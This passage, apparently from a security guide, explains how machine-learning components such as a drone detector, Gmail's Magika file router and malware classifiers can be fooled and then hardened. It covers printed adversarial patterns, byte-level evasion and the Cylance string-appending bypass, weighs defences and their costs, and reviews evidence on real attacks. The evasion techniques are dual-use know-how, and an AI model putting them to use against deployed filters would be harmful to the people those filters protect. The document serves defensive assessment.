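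They also proved that an attack can exist in the problem space only if a corresponding one exists in the feature space. Assessors can therefore start with cheap digital tests. If they could prove that no digital change within the attacker's reach fools the detector, they could skip the test flights for that attack. Usually they have only searched for such a change and failed to find one, which is much weaker evidence than a proof. A successful digital attack does not show that a printed version would work on a moving drone.

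### From fooled frames to missed alarms

The tower needs a minute to clear the runway, so the assessors count an alarm as missed if it leaves less time than that. They test two printed patterns. One, designed to work from all angles, hides the drone from the detector in 60% of frames. The other, designed for a drone flying straight at the camera, hides it in 55% of frames on average. The all-angle pattern is slightly more dangerous if judged by the component's score.

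The alarm stays silent when the detector finds the drone in four or fewer of the 20 frames. If it finds the drone in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, then

$$P(\text{missed})=\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}.$$

With the all-angle pattern, $p$ is 40% on every approach and the airport misses 5% of alarms. With the head-on pattern, $p$ depends on the approach. In test flights, the drone faces the camera half of the time, and the detector then finds it in only 10% of frames. On the other half of the flights, the detector finds the drone in 80% of frames. The airport misses 96% of alarms on the first half and almost none on the second, or 48% overall. Putting the average $p$ of 45% into the formula gives 2%, which is far too low. An attacker who knows where the camera stands can fly straight at it every time, so that the airport misses 96% of alarms.

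The assessors also find that flying the drone along a path that resembles a bird's gets it past the detector on 25% of flights, because the bird filter discards it.

To compare the attacks, they estimate what each would cost. If preparation costs $F$, each flight costs $c$ and a flight succeeds with probability $q$, the attacker needs $1/q$ flights on average, so

$$\text{expected cost}=F+\frac{c}{q}.$$

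Each flight costs an estimated £1,000, which covers the drone and the risk of arrest. Designing either pattern takes £5,000 of skilled work, and practising the bird-like flight costs £500.

| Attack | Component fooled | Alarms missed | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-angle pattern | Detector, 60% of frames | 5% | £24,600 |
| Head-on pattern | Detector, 55% of frames | 48% | £7,100 |
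| Bird-like flight | Bird filter, 25% of flights | 25% | £4,500 |

The worst attack depends on the measure used. The all-angle pattern is the worst by component score, though it hardly threatens the airport. The head-on pattern is the worst by missed-alarm rate. An attacker who wants to spend as little as possible would choose the bird-like flight, which does not involve the public detector.

The cost estimate is the most useful of the three for deciding what to repair first, but also the least certain, because it depends on guesses about wages and the risk of arrest. It can also change suddenly. If somebody publishes the head-on pattern, the next attacker pays almost nothing for preparation and the expected cost falls to about £2,100, less than half that of the bird-like flight. Publication is especially dangerous when the detector is public, because the same pattern may work at other airports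 that built on that detector.

Testing the whole system can also show whether an attacker can get past several sensors by fooling only one. Biggio and colleagues examined a system that checks both a person's face and their fingerprint, using recorded match scores from 517 people. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, but about 10% of those with a perfect copy of the face and 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These figures may be too pessimistic because real copies are rarely perfect, but they show that a strong match on one trait could outweigh a poor match on the other. An impostor would therefore not always have to fake both, contrary to what many designers assumed.

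### Testing the repair

Suppose the airport adds a second camera that sees approaching drones from the side. The contractor repeats the flights with the head-on pattern, the new camera finds the drone nearly every time, and missed alarms fall almost to zero. This shows only that the old attack no longer works. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains, an adaptive attack on a modified defence has to take the modification into account. An attacker who learned about the second camera would switch to another attack, and the cheapest is still the bird-like flight, which costs £4,500. It still works because neither camera turns towards an object that the bird filter has discarded.

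The contractor could instead set the alarm to sound after two detections rather than five, which would cut missed alarms with the head-on pattern from 48% to 20%. But suppose the cameras examine 2,000 objects a week, nearly all of them birds, and the detector mistakes a bird for a drone in 2% of frames. If those mistakes are independent, false alarms rise from one every 13 weeks to about 120 a week. Tower staff would soon ignore the alarm or turn it off, so a retest has to repeat both the attacks and the measurements on ordinary inputs.

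The Gmail team's retest was adaptive. Nasr and colleagues assumed that an attacker would know about the new byte scrambling and lack only the key, so they trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. They also considered an attacker who queries the repaired model directly, and found that this works better than transferring an attack from substitutes.

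### Common errors

Even specialists often get these tests wrong. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, all from the four leading security conferences, for ten common errors. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and 73% used information in training that would not be available in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, and more than half tested only in the laboratory. The papers discussed only 22% of the errors found in them. These figures include errors that were only partly present, and the reviewers chose the papers as examples, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

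To show how unrepresentative data can mislead, Arp and colleagues tested DREBIN on two datasets containing the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One dataset added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and DREBIN recognised 96% of them. The other added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and DREBIN recognised 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google Play's web address, so the classifier had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. The drone detector could go wrong in the same way if the contractor photographed drones on clear days and birds on cloudy ones.

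It is just as easy to accidentally use information that should not be available. If the contractor randomly splits a video's frames between training and testing, the detector will have been trained on frames almost identical to the test frames. Keeping all the frames from each video in the same set avoids this.

Another error is to ignore how rare attacks are. If there are 100 harmless inputs for every attack, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. The ratio is far worse at the airport. If a real drone appears once in ten weeks, the alarm with the lower threshold sounds falsely about 1,200 times for each drone.

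### Shared frameworks and test programmes

Assessors can look up attacks in the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Assessors can use its index as a checklist for the threat model, giving a reason for each attack they exclude. For example, after reading the entry on attacks that waste computing power, the airport's assessors might ask whether a cloud of balloons could keep the camera busy while a drone flew past. Vassilev and colleagues also describe countermeasures and their limits, but deliberately give no advice on how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who copies the taxonomy's attack codes into a report should look for a corrected version, because in June 2025 NIST announced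 an error on the page where the index begins.

ATLAS, a public database run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes what attackers do before and after they fool a model, such as finding out which model a company uses. It illustrates these techniques with case studies of real incidents and research exercises. Assessors can use NIST's taxonomy to identify possible attacks and ATLAS to work out how an attacker would combine several steps.

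GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, funded research on defences and free tools for evaluating them. One of these tools, Armory, runs attacks and defences under repeatable conditions. Such tools make it easier to find out that a model is vulnerable. A model that withstands their standard attacks still needs an adaptive test, which uses attacks designed to defeat that model's particular defences.

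SABER, a newer programme, addresses the lack of tests outside the laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI models under operational conditions, so the risks to military systems in use "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a *red team*, a group with permission to attack a system as a real opponent would. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan with four rounds of exercises on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft.

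Two parts of SABER's plan would also suit the airport. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the red team to consider effects on several sensors, such as a vehicle's cameras and lidar. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the system, to find out how much an attacker's access matters. A red team at the airport would get a drone, a budget and a closed runway, and could combine a printed pattern with an unusual route or a fault in the contractor's software. Proposals for SABER were due in May 2025, so the programme is probably still running. DARPA's descriptions of it contain plans but no results.

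### What testing cannot show

Attacking a system can prove that it is vulnerable, but not that it is secure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal", because a defender would have to show that no attack works, including those nobody has thought of. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had all looked robust in earlier tests.

Even for a known attack, a small test leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the airport flies 30 drones with a new pattern and the alarm sounds every time. If the pattern prevented the alarm from sounding on 9.5% of flights, the chance of no failures in 30 flights would still be $0.905^{30}$, or about 5%. Random testing is even worse at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

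For certain networks, researchers can prove mathematically that no change below a stated size will alter the answer for a particular input, which rules out some attacks altogether. But the proof covers only that input, and the airport cannot list in advance every picture its cameras will take. The changes covered are also usually much smaller than those made by a printed film on a drone. Testing also cannot rule out a skilfully built backdoor.

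The assessors should therefore report how hard they tried as well as what they found. For example, they could support a statement that three specialists with the code and weights spent four weeks on the repaired alarm and found no attack that would cost less than £20,000. They cannot support the broader claim that the alarm is secure. The airport can compare the £20,000 figure with what its likely attackers could spend, and reconsider it whenever the contractor updates a model or somebody publishes a new attack.

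## What can be done to harden a borrowed component, and what does it cost?

An integrator who finds that a model is easy to fool can change the model or the system around it. For Gmail, Google changed the model, Magika. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports trials of six defences, of which Google deployed one. The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the filter. They did not try to make it impossible to fool, which nobody has managed for a network of this kind.

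In every trial, the attacker knows Magika's design and can train substitute models on similar files, but does not have the private model's parameters or any secret key.

### Private versions of the public model

The simplest defence is to retrain Magika and keep the new model private. Training starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, so a second run produces different parameters. Retraining cut the success rate of the ten-byte attack from 90% to 35% and did not change accuracy on unmodified files.

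Even 35% is a lot for a malware filter. An attacker with five different malicious files would have an 88% chance of getting at least one of them misrouted, if each had an independent 35% chance. The attacker can also change more bytes, or train $N$ substitutes $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and look for one altered file $x'$ that raises their average error:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_j(x'),y\big).$$

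A change that exploits a quirk of one substitute does little to the others. The search therefore favours changes that exploit something all the substitutes have learned, which the private model has probably learned too. Adding one substitute made the attack noticeably more effective, and with enough of them it became almost as effective as one developed on the private model itself.

The researchers next gave the private model a different architecture, varying the number and size of its layers. An attacker with a single substitute then had to change more bytes. The attacker responded by training substitutes with many different architectures and fooling them all at once. This raised the success rate again but did not guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

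The third defence hid which bytes the model reads. The private model still read 1,536 bytes in three segments, but each segment could start up to a few hundred bytes away from its public position. This made an attack from a single substitute model much less effective. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with random positions got the success rate back above 90%, and one who first narrowed down the positions with test files needed fewer substitutes. The attack still took more effort than one on a plain retrained copy, but there were too few possible positions to keep the real ones secret.

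### Making the public model less useful

*Similarity unpairing* changes the public model and leaves the private one alone. Hong and colleagues invented it for companies that publish a small version of a private model. The maintainer fine-tunes the public model to stay accurate while its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. With $g_{\theta'}$ for the public model's gradient, $g_\theta$ for the private model's and $\lambda$ for the weight given to the second goal, training looks for

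$$\min_{\theta'}\;\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big)+\lambda\cos\big(g_{\theta'}(x),g_{\theta}(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In the linear gun detector, the attacker shifts the score by twice the cosine, so at a cosine of 0 an attack works no better than random noise. Pushing the cosine far below 0 would backfire, because an attacker who knew about it could reverse every change.

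Hong and colleagues report in their introduction that, on image networks, unpairing made attacks transfer 50% to 80% less and forced attackers to use two to ten times as many queries. Their abstract gives larger figures, with transfer reduced by up to 90% and 10 to 100 times as many queries. They also considered a perfect solution: building the public model with separate data, code and design, so that an attacker could learn nothing from it that they could not have found out alone. They rejected it because the company would have to maintain both sets, and because a small model trained from scratch is usually less accurate than one derived from a large model.

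For Magika, ten passes of unpairing hardly affected the public model's accuracy and made it less useful to an attacker who had only that model. But when the attacker applied the same fine-tuning to the public model several times and attacked all the resulting versions together, the number of bytes needed for 90% success dropped sharply. Also, only the maintainer can do the unpairing, and anyone who has already downloaded the original model can keep using it.

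### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most successful general defence against adversarial examples. For each file in a training batch, the researchers used the gradient to find the most damaging way to change up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. They then trained the private model for up to 100 passes through the data to give the correct type for both the original and altered files.

The trained model resisted small changes, but the attack's success rate approached 100% once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, and nothing stops a real attacker from doing so. Raising the limit used in training reduced accuracy on unmodified inputs from 99% to 97% at 10 bytes, and to below 90% at 15.

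The fall of two percentage points in accuracy triples the errors. If the same rates held for 200 billion files a week, Magika would misidentify six billion instead of two billion, nearly all of them harmless files from ordinary users. The researchers did not develop the method further. Their version may have underperformed because they created the altered files by attacking the public model. Adversarial training more often attacks the model being trained, which takes more computation but lets the attacks adapt as the model improves.

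### Scrambling the input with a secret key

Google deployed a defence that uses part of AES, the cipher that protects most web traffic. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. Each round of AES replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of a secret key. Ordinary AES encryption takes at least ten rounds, but Gmail applies only one to each block and gives the result to a private network that Google trained on files scrambled with the same key.

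In a standard round, changing one byte of a block changes four of the 16 scrambled bytes. Altering a byte from 10 to 200 changes those four bytes differently under the attacker's key than under Gmail's, so a change that makes a substitute model output "ZIP" has an unrelated effect on Gmail's network. The attacker covered the possible byte positions with substitute models but cannot do the same for the possible keys, because there are at least $2^{128}$ of them.

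One round also preserves patterns that the network can learn. If the first blocks of two PDFs differ by one byte, they still share 12 of their 16 bytes after scrambling, and the network can learn that those values suggest a PDF. After two standard rounds, that single difference would reach all 16 bytes and the blocks would look unrelated, so the network could do little more than memorise exact blocks. The researchers found that one round had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds lowered it significantly. Accuracy also fell significantly with a version of AES in which each block's result affects the next, because an early difference then changes every later block.

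One round of scrambling would be useless for hiding a message, because anyone with a few matching pairs of original and scrambled blocks could work out the key. But someone attacking Gmail sees only what happens to the email, not the scrambled bytes.

In the test described earlier, an attacker who used 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes errors. The result is strong evidence that the defence resists the obvious attack, but its inventors ran the test themselves, and such tests have often been too weak. Google has published the code, so outsiders can test the defence too.

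The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. For 200 billion files a week, that would take about a third of one processor core, compared with about 2,000 cores for Magika itself. Training the private model takes more work. An outside integrator can use the published code but not Google's training data, so it would have to collect and label millions of files. It would also have to retrain the model whenever the key leaked or it wanted to recognise new file types.

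### What the key does not stop

The researchers claim only that the public model no longer helps an attacker. An attacker who steals both the key and the parameters can again carry out the original white-box attack. If only the key is stolen, the attacker can train substitutes that use it, which would probably make the defence about as weak as a plain retrained copy.

An attacker can also query the private model directly, which worked better than transfer in the researchers' tests, but searching this way through email would be slow. Even with gradients to guide it, the attack on the public model kept improving until it tried about 8,000 candidate changes at each step. A filter that limits attempts would make this much harder.

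Large changes also remain a problem. The 20% result covers changes of up to 50 bytes, but in most common binary formats the researchers could make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of a file without affecting what it does.

It is also unclear whether the method would suit harder tasks. The researchers suspect that it works for Magika because file types differ so much that the differences survive scrambling. Harmless and malicious Windows programs, for example, may differ in subtler ways. Image researchers had already tried secret keys, starting with methods like the one in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020). *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites evidence that attacks transfer less between models with different keys, even when the models share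 the same design. But according to *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), carefully designed attacks got past earlier methods, which were also hard to train on large collections of photographs.

### Certified malware detectors

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that somebody tried. A *certified* defence has the kind of mathematical proof mentioned earlier, which covers every change within a stated limit.

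Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certified MalConv, a public neural network that reads the bytes of Windows programs. Their detector makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each at random, classifies what is left and takes a vote. Suppose it deletes each byte with probability $p$ and an attacker has changed $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a copy has lost every changed byte and so looks exactly as it could have looked without the attack. If the correct answer originally had a share $\mu$ of the votes, the attacker can lower it only so far:

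$$\text{share after the attack}\;\ge\;\mu-(1-p^{r}).$$

The answer is safe while this stays above one half. With $p=99.5\%$ and a unanimous vote, that allows up to 138 changed bytes. The formula also covers inserted and deleted bytes.

Deleting more bytes strengthens the guarantee but leaves the network less to work with. These are the results on one collection of programs:

| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified change |
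|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At the 99.5% setting, the detector was correct and certified against 128 changed bytes on 91% of files. Clean accuracy dropped much more on a second collection, drawn from VirusTotal, where a guarantee against 68 changed bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%. An integrator therefore cannot assume that the figures in the table will hold for their own files.

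The detector also has to classify about 1,000 copies of each file. If Magika needed 1,000 runs at 6 milliseconds each, it would take six seconds per file, and Gmail would need about two million cores instead of 2,000. The guarantee covers changes of only 137 bytes, typically 0.06% of a file, and attackers can change far more. The detector still did better than the ordinary one against four of six published attacks that could make unlimited changes.

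Two later studies try to reduce the drawbacks of hardening. In one, *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete a larger share of long inputs than of short ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. They report that the number of altered inputs covered by a typical certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That may mean only about five more edits, because each additional edit to a text multiplies the number of possible results by perhaps a million. They tested the method on text, not malware.

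Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, classify each program by a vote over only 50 altered versions of it. They alter 2,381 measurements taken from the program, such as details of its header, instead of its bytes. Clean accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for the ordinary detector. With random noise in 40% of the groups of measurements, the new detector recognised 99.6% of malware and the ordinary one 87.0%.

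However, random noise is a weak test. In the more realistic test, where a program automatically rewrote the malware without added noise, the ordinary detector recognised 99.80% and the new one 99.86%. The guarantee is also doubtful, because its formula comes from a theorem about adding noise to every input value, while Giri and colleagues add noise to only some values and set others to zero.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue, like the Magika researchers, that the size of a change matters little in malware. They limit the kind of change instead. Attackers without a program's source code can easily add material to it but find it difficult to remove any. A detector can therefore use only measurements that added material cannot lower, such as the number of sections, and a scoring rule that never falls when a measurement rises. If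 $\varphi(P)$ stands for the measurements of program $P$ and $P'$ is the same program with material added, then

$$\varphi(P')\ge\varphi(P)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\varphi(P'))\ge f(\varphi(P)).$$

Once the detector has flagged a program, an attacker cannot get it cleared by adding material to it. The drawback is that the detector must ignore any evidence of harmlessness that an attacker could add, such as text copied from a well-known program. Gimenez and colleagues identified only 40 suitable measurements, compared with thousands in ordinary detectors, and note that earlier detectors of this type lost a lot of accuracy. They also propose a version that learns from examples which combinations of measurements attackers cannot lower. This version can use more of the usual measurements, but its protection depends on the attacker's methods having appeared in its training examples.

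This approach would not help Magika directly. The only dangerous error for a malware detector is classifying a malicious file as harmless, but a router like Magika can do harm by confusing any file type with any other.

### Robust public encoders

An integrator who builds on a public image encoder may be able to download a hardened one instead of training it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applied adversarial training to CLIP using 100,000 captioned web images. Across 14 datasets, the hardened encoder averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 33.6% when an attacker could change each colour value by 1 on a scale of 255. The hardened CIFAR-10 models described earlier were tested against changes of up to 8. A security filter built on this encoder would still need other protection, because the encoder fails on about two thirds of pictures under these faint changes.

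A system that handles both pictures and text needs a hardened image encoder and a hardened text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that versions of CLIP resisted attacks on both images and text only when both encoders were robust. The robust text encoder reduced accuracy on images only slightly. Without it, accuracy on news articles fell to nearly zero when an attacker could change four or more characters.

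The integrator can also adversarially fine-tune the component, but this can make it less accurate on unaltered images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier method that raised accuracy on adversarial images from 36% to 62% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82% to 69%. Their own method combines two adversarially fine-tuned public encoders with a third trained only on the integrator's ordinary data, and gives more weight to the encoders that are more confident about a given image.

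The title's claim of "zero sacrifice" is roughly true on average but not in every case. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.6%, but with one encoder it fell by 3.8 points. On photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 66% to 95%, probably because the third encoder was trained on house numbers and the public one was not. The integrator has to run three encoders instead of one. The attacker in the threat model prepares images on a public encoder, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to make the wrong encoder confident.

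### Letting the model raise alarms but not cancel them

Changing the system around a model is often quicker than changing the model. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, guarding an unchanged model with separate defences worked better than retraining it, because engineers could add a new defence as soon as they discovered an attack.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector with three layers and measured how long each takes. The first layer takes hundredths of a second to compare a program with known signatures. The second, a model that examines the file without running it, takes a fraction of a second. The third, which runs the program in an emulator and gives a record of its behaviour to another model, takes several seconds.

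In the standard version, the second layer can only flag programs as malware. It sends all others to the emulator, so the system takes at least four seconds per file on average. Letting the second layer also clear programs it rated almost certainly harmless made the system about ten times faster. Even at the most permissive setting, which cleared any program with an estimated chance of malware below 3.7%, the system detected about 96% of ordinary malware with 1% false alarms.

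Under attack, the standard version was the most robust overall. The generous setting let an attacker get through the whole system by fooling only the second layer. In the fastest version, the last layer stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it, because its developers had trained it only on the few programs that the second layer was unsure about. With a cut-off of about 0.3% and a last layer trained on all the data, the system kept most of the speed and nearly all the robustness.

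The signatures also worked better when they were secret. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. An integrator who copies a public list of signatures should expect a rate closer to 25%. All of these attacks targeted the first two layers, so an attacker who also disguised a program's behaviour would probably succeed more often.

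A file router can similarly let the model add scanners but never remove them. If an older tool identifies a file as a PDF and Magika identifies it as a ZIP, the file goes to both the PDF and ZIP scanners, so an attacker has to make both tools misidentify the file.

A filter can also send a file to several scanners when the router is unsure of its type. If this happens with 3% of files and each goes to five scanners instead of one, total scanning rises by 12%. The extra scanners help more with ordinary mistakes than with attacks, because an attacker who has the model can keep changing bytes until the model confidently gives the wrong type. Disagreement between tools that work differently is a better warning sign than the router's uncertainty. For video, Evtimov and colleagues suggest looking for answers that change from frame to frame, since physical adversarial objects often fool a model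 in some frames but not others.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Login pages lock an account after several wrong passwords, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that systems built on models should treat repeated attacks the same way. Failed attacks are hard to recognise, however, because inputs reach a filter without a label showing which came from an attacker.

One defense is to look for nearly identical inputs, because an attacker who searches by querying usually sends many slightly changed versions of one input. Suppose a mail filter hashes every run of 16 consecutive bytes that Magika reads. Changing one byte affects at most 16 of the 1,521 runs, so two attempts that differ by one byte would share about 99% of their hashes. A detector called Blacklight works on this principle. In the tests in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, it usually caught attackers at their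 next query unless their first change had already succeeded.

Attackers can adapt to this as well. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of each change to keep successive queries just below the similarity threshold. Harmless inputs can also resemble one another and set off false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, and a company's monthly invoices would cause the same problem in an email filter. A filter could respond to similar files with extra scanning instead of a ban, so that a false alarm would only use more computing time.

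Limiting the number of attempts does nothing against an attacker who prepares everything on a public copy of the model and sends a single file. Limits are most useful when the model is private or keyed, because the attacker then has to query the deployed system.

### Safe defaults and monitoring

Every component sometimes fails to give an answer, and the integrator has to decide what happens then. Ponte and colleagues point out that treating a file that crashes the analysis as harmless lets malware through, while treating it as malicious raises false alarms. For an attachment, sending the file to every scanner or holding it for further review may be a reasonable compromise. Limiting how many files from one sender can be waiting at once would make the queue harder to flood.

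Simple rules can protect a model from cases it handles badly. The attack on Gmail depended on removing the PDF's extension. A filter that sent every attachment without an extension to several scanners would have blocked this attack, or at least forced the attacker to fool the PDF scanner too.

Input checks can themselves be fragile, especially if they use another model. Evtimov and colleagues found that methods for rejecting invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected. One reason is a lack of data. Photo collections, for example, rarely label a printed picture of a road sign differently from a real sign.

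Monitoring helps because a misrouted file does not set off an alarm. A mail service could choose one file in every 1,000 at random and run it through all its scanners, regardless of where the router sends it. With ten scanners, this would add about 1% to the total scanning. Random checks are good at finding campaigns. If an attacker sent 10,000 copies of a misrouted file, the service would check about ten of them, and the chance of checking none would be less than 0.01%. But the checks would rarely stop a targeted attack, because a single email sent to one victim would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding them.

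### If the integrator cannot retrain

An integrator with no training data or specialists cannot make most of the changes to the model itself. Scrambling the input of an unchanged network would make its answers useless. Taking a majority vote over the model's answers to randomly altered copies of the input needs no access to the parameters, but it generally works poorly with a model that wasn't trained for it. The integrator can still switch to a public model that somebody else has hardened, accept lower accuracy on inputs that haven't been tampered with, and test the model against the attacks they expect.

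Otherwise they have to make the system depend less on the model. The online marketplace could keep its gun classifier unchanged but stop publishing a listing just because the classifier labels the photograph "hairdryer". It could send every listing from a new seller to a reviewer, check a random sample of the rest and limit how often a seller may replace a rejected photograph. These measures take up reviewers' time and delay honest sellers. If the marketplace has enough reviewers to check every listing, it can use the classifier only to decide which ones they see first, so that a wrong label delays a review but does not put a gun on sale.

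## How often do such attacks happen, and when is hardening worth paying for?

Criminals regularly try to fool security models, but there are hardly any public records of them using the calculated adversarial examples that researchers study. Sceptics therefore argue that most organisations should pay for other protections first. Their evidence about what attackers do today is good, but much of it comes from systems whose models the attackers could not download.

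### What attackers do instead

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence for the sceptical view. Four of its six authors worked for Meta, Norton or the AI security company Robust Intelligence. They searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The word "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese reported that the search had found no real incident stemming from adversarial examples.

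The researchers then studied the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to look for signs such as copied logos. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages linked to the 40 most commonly imitated sites. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The phishers had restyled the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped it (20) or left the name out (16). Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none of the tricks requires access to a model.

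Skilled attackers also preferred simpler methods in a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors with substitute models, but they switched to using their knowledge of web pages to rewrite the pages' code because the contest rewarded sending fewer queries. They needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries and had finished by day 12. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack would count as taking less effort.

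Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to block, not calculating an adversarial example. Criminals also have plenty of cheaper attacks that already work. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* found that the checks built into the Chrome browser detected only 14% of phishing sites, so phishers have little reason to calculate adversarial examples to get past them.

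Large systems also have defences around the model. Facebook checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether it behaves like a normal user's before relying on classifiers that examine the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check caught them. If each of these four layers independently stopped 70% of spam, 0.8% would get through. A spammer who could fool the content classifier every time would still get only 2.7% through.

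This protection is weaker against people who are not spammers. Apruzzese and colleagues note that genuine users also post banned content, such as gun sales. If a real person with an old account lists one pistol, the first three layers have little to detect, so the outcome depends mostly on the classifier.

### Network intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in a network's traffic, are among the hardest targets for calculated attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evading them is impractical, especially when the model keeps changing. An attack prepared on one version of the model may fail after the model is updated.

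*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives further reasons why gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems are difficult. Outsiders do not have the deployed model's gradients, and these systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. The measurements that describe traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more likely threat, and expensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit.

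Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do, so they add reasons for scepticism but no independent count of attacks. One of those reasons, that attackers lack access to the model's gradients, fails when an integrator runs a downloaded public detector unchanged. Anyone can download the same detector and compute its gradients, though an attacker still has to produce traffic that works.

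### Bypasses of commercial products

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) labels each of its case studies as an exercise or an incident. Of the first 66 cases in its July 2026 edition, 48 are exercises and 18 are incidents. These are the main ones in which somebody got past a commercial or government classifier:

| Target | Who attacked it | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus (2019) | Skylight, a security company | Research |
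| Proofpoint email filter (2019) | Silent Break Security | Research |
| Palo Alto Networks malware traffic detector (2020) | The company's own researchers | Research |
| Kaspersky antimalware model (2021) | The company's own researchers | Research |
| Commercial phishing detector (2022) | Unknown phishers | Crime |
| Shanghai tax office's face check (from 2018) | Two people, who collected $77 million | Crime |
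| ID.me identity check in California (2020–2021) | One person, who collected at least $3.4 million | Crime |

The criminals used simple methods. The pair in Shanghai fed false video to the face check, and the man in California wore the same wig in his selfies as in the photographs on his forged driving licences. In the phishing case, which Apruzzese and colleagues studied, MITRE reports that the altered logos fooled the model that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the system flagged the pages.

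The research cases show that much stronger attacks were possible. Skylight found that Cylance's neural network was strongly biased towards one computer game. Adding a fixed list of text strings to a malicious file made the product treat it as harmless. According to the AI Incident Database, this worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the malware families Zeus and Dridex among those successfully modified, and product versions before 21 July 2019 as vulnerable. Researchers also built a copy of the model in Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

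Skylight reverse-engineered the product to find the bias, but anyone who had the list of strings could then have used it on almost any file. Attackers may therefore never need to calculate a gradient, as sceptics rightly argue, but they can still exploit a fragile model.

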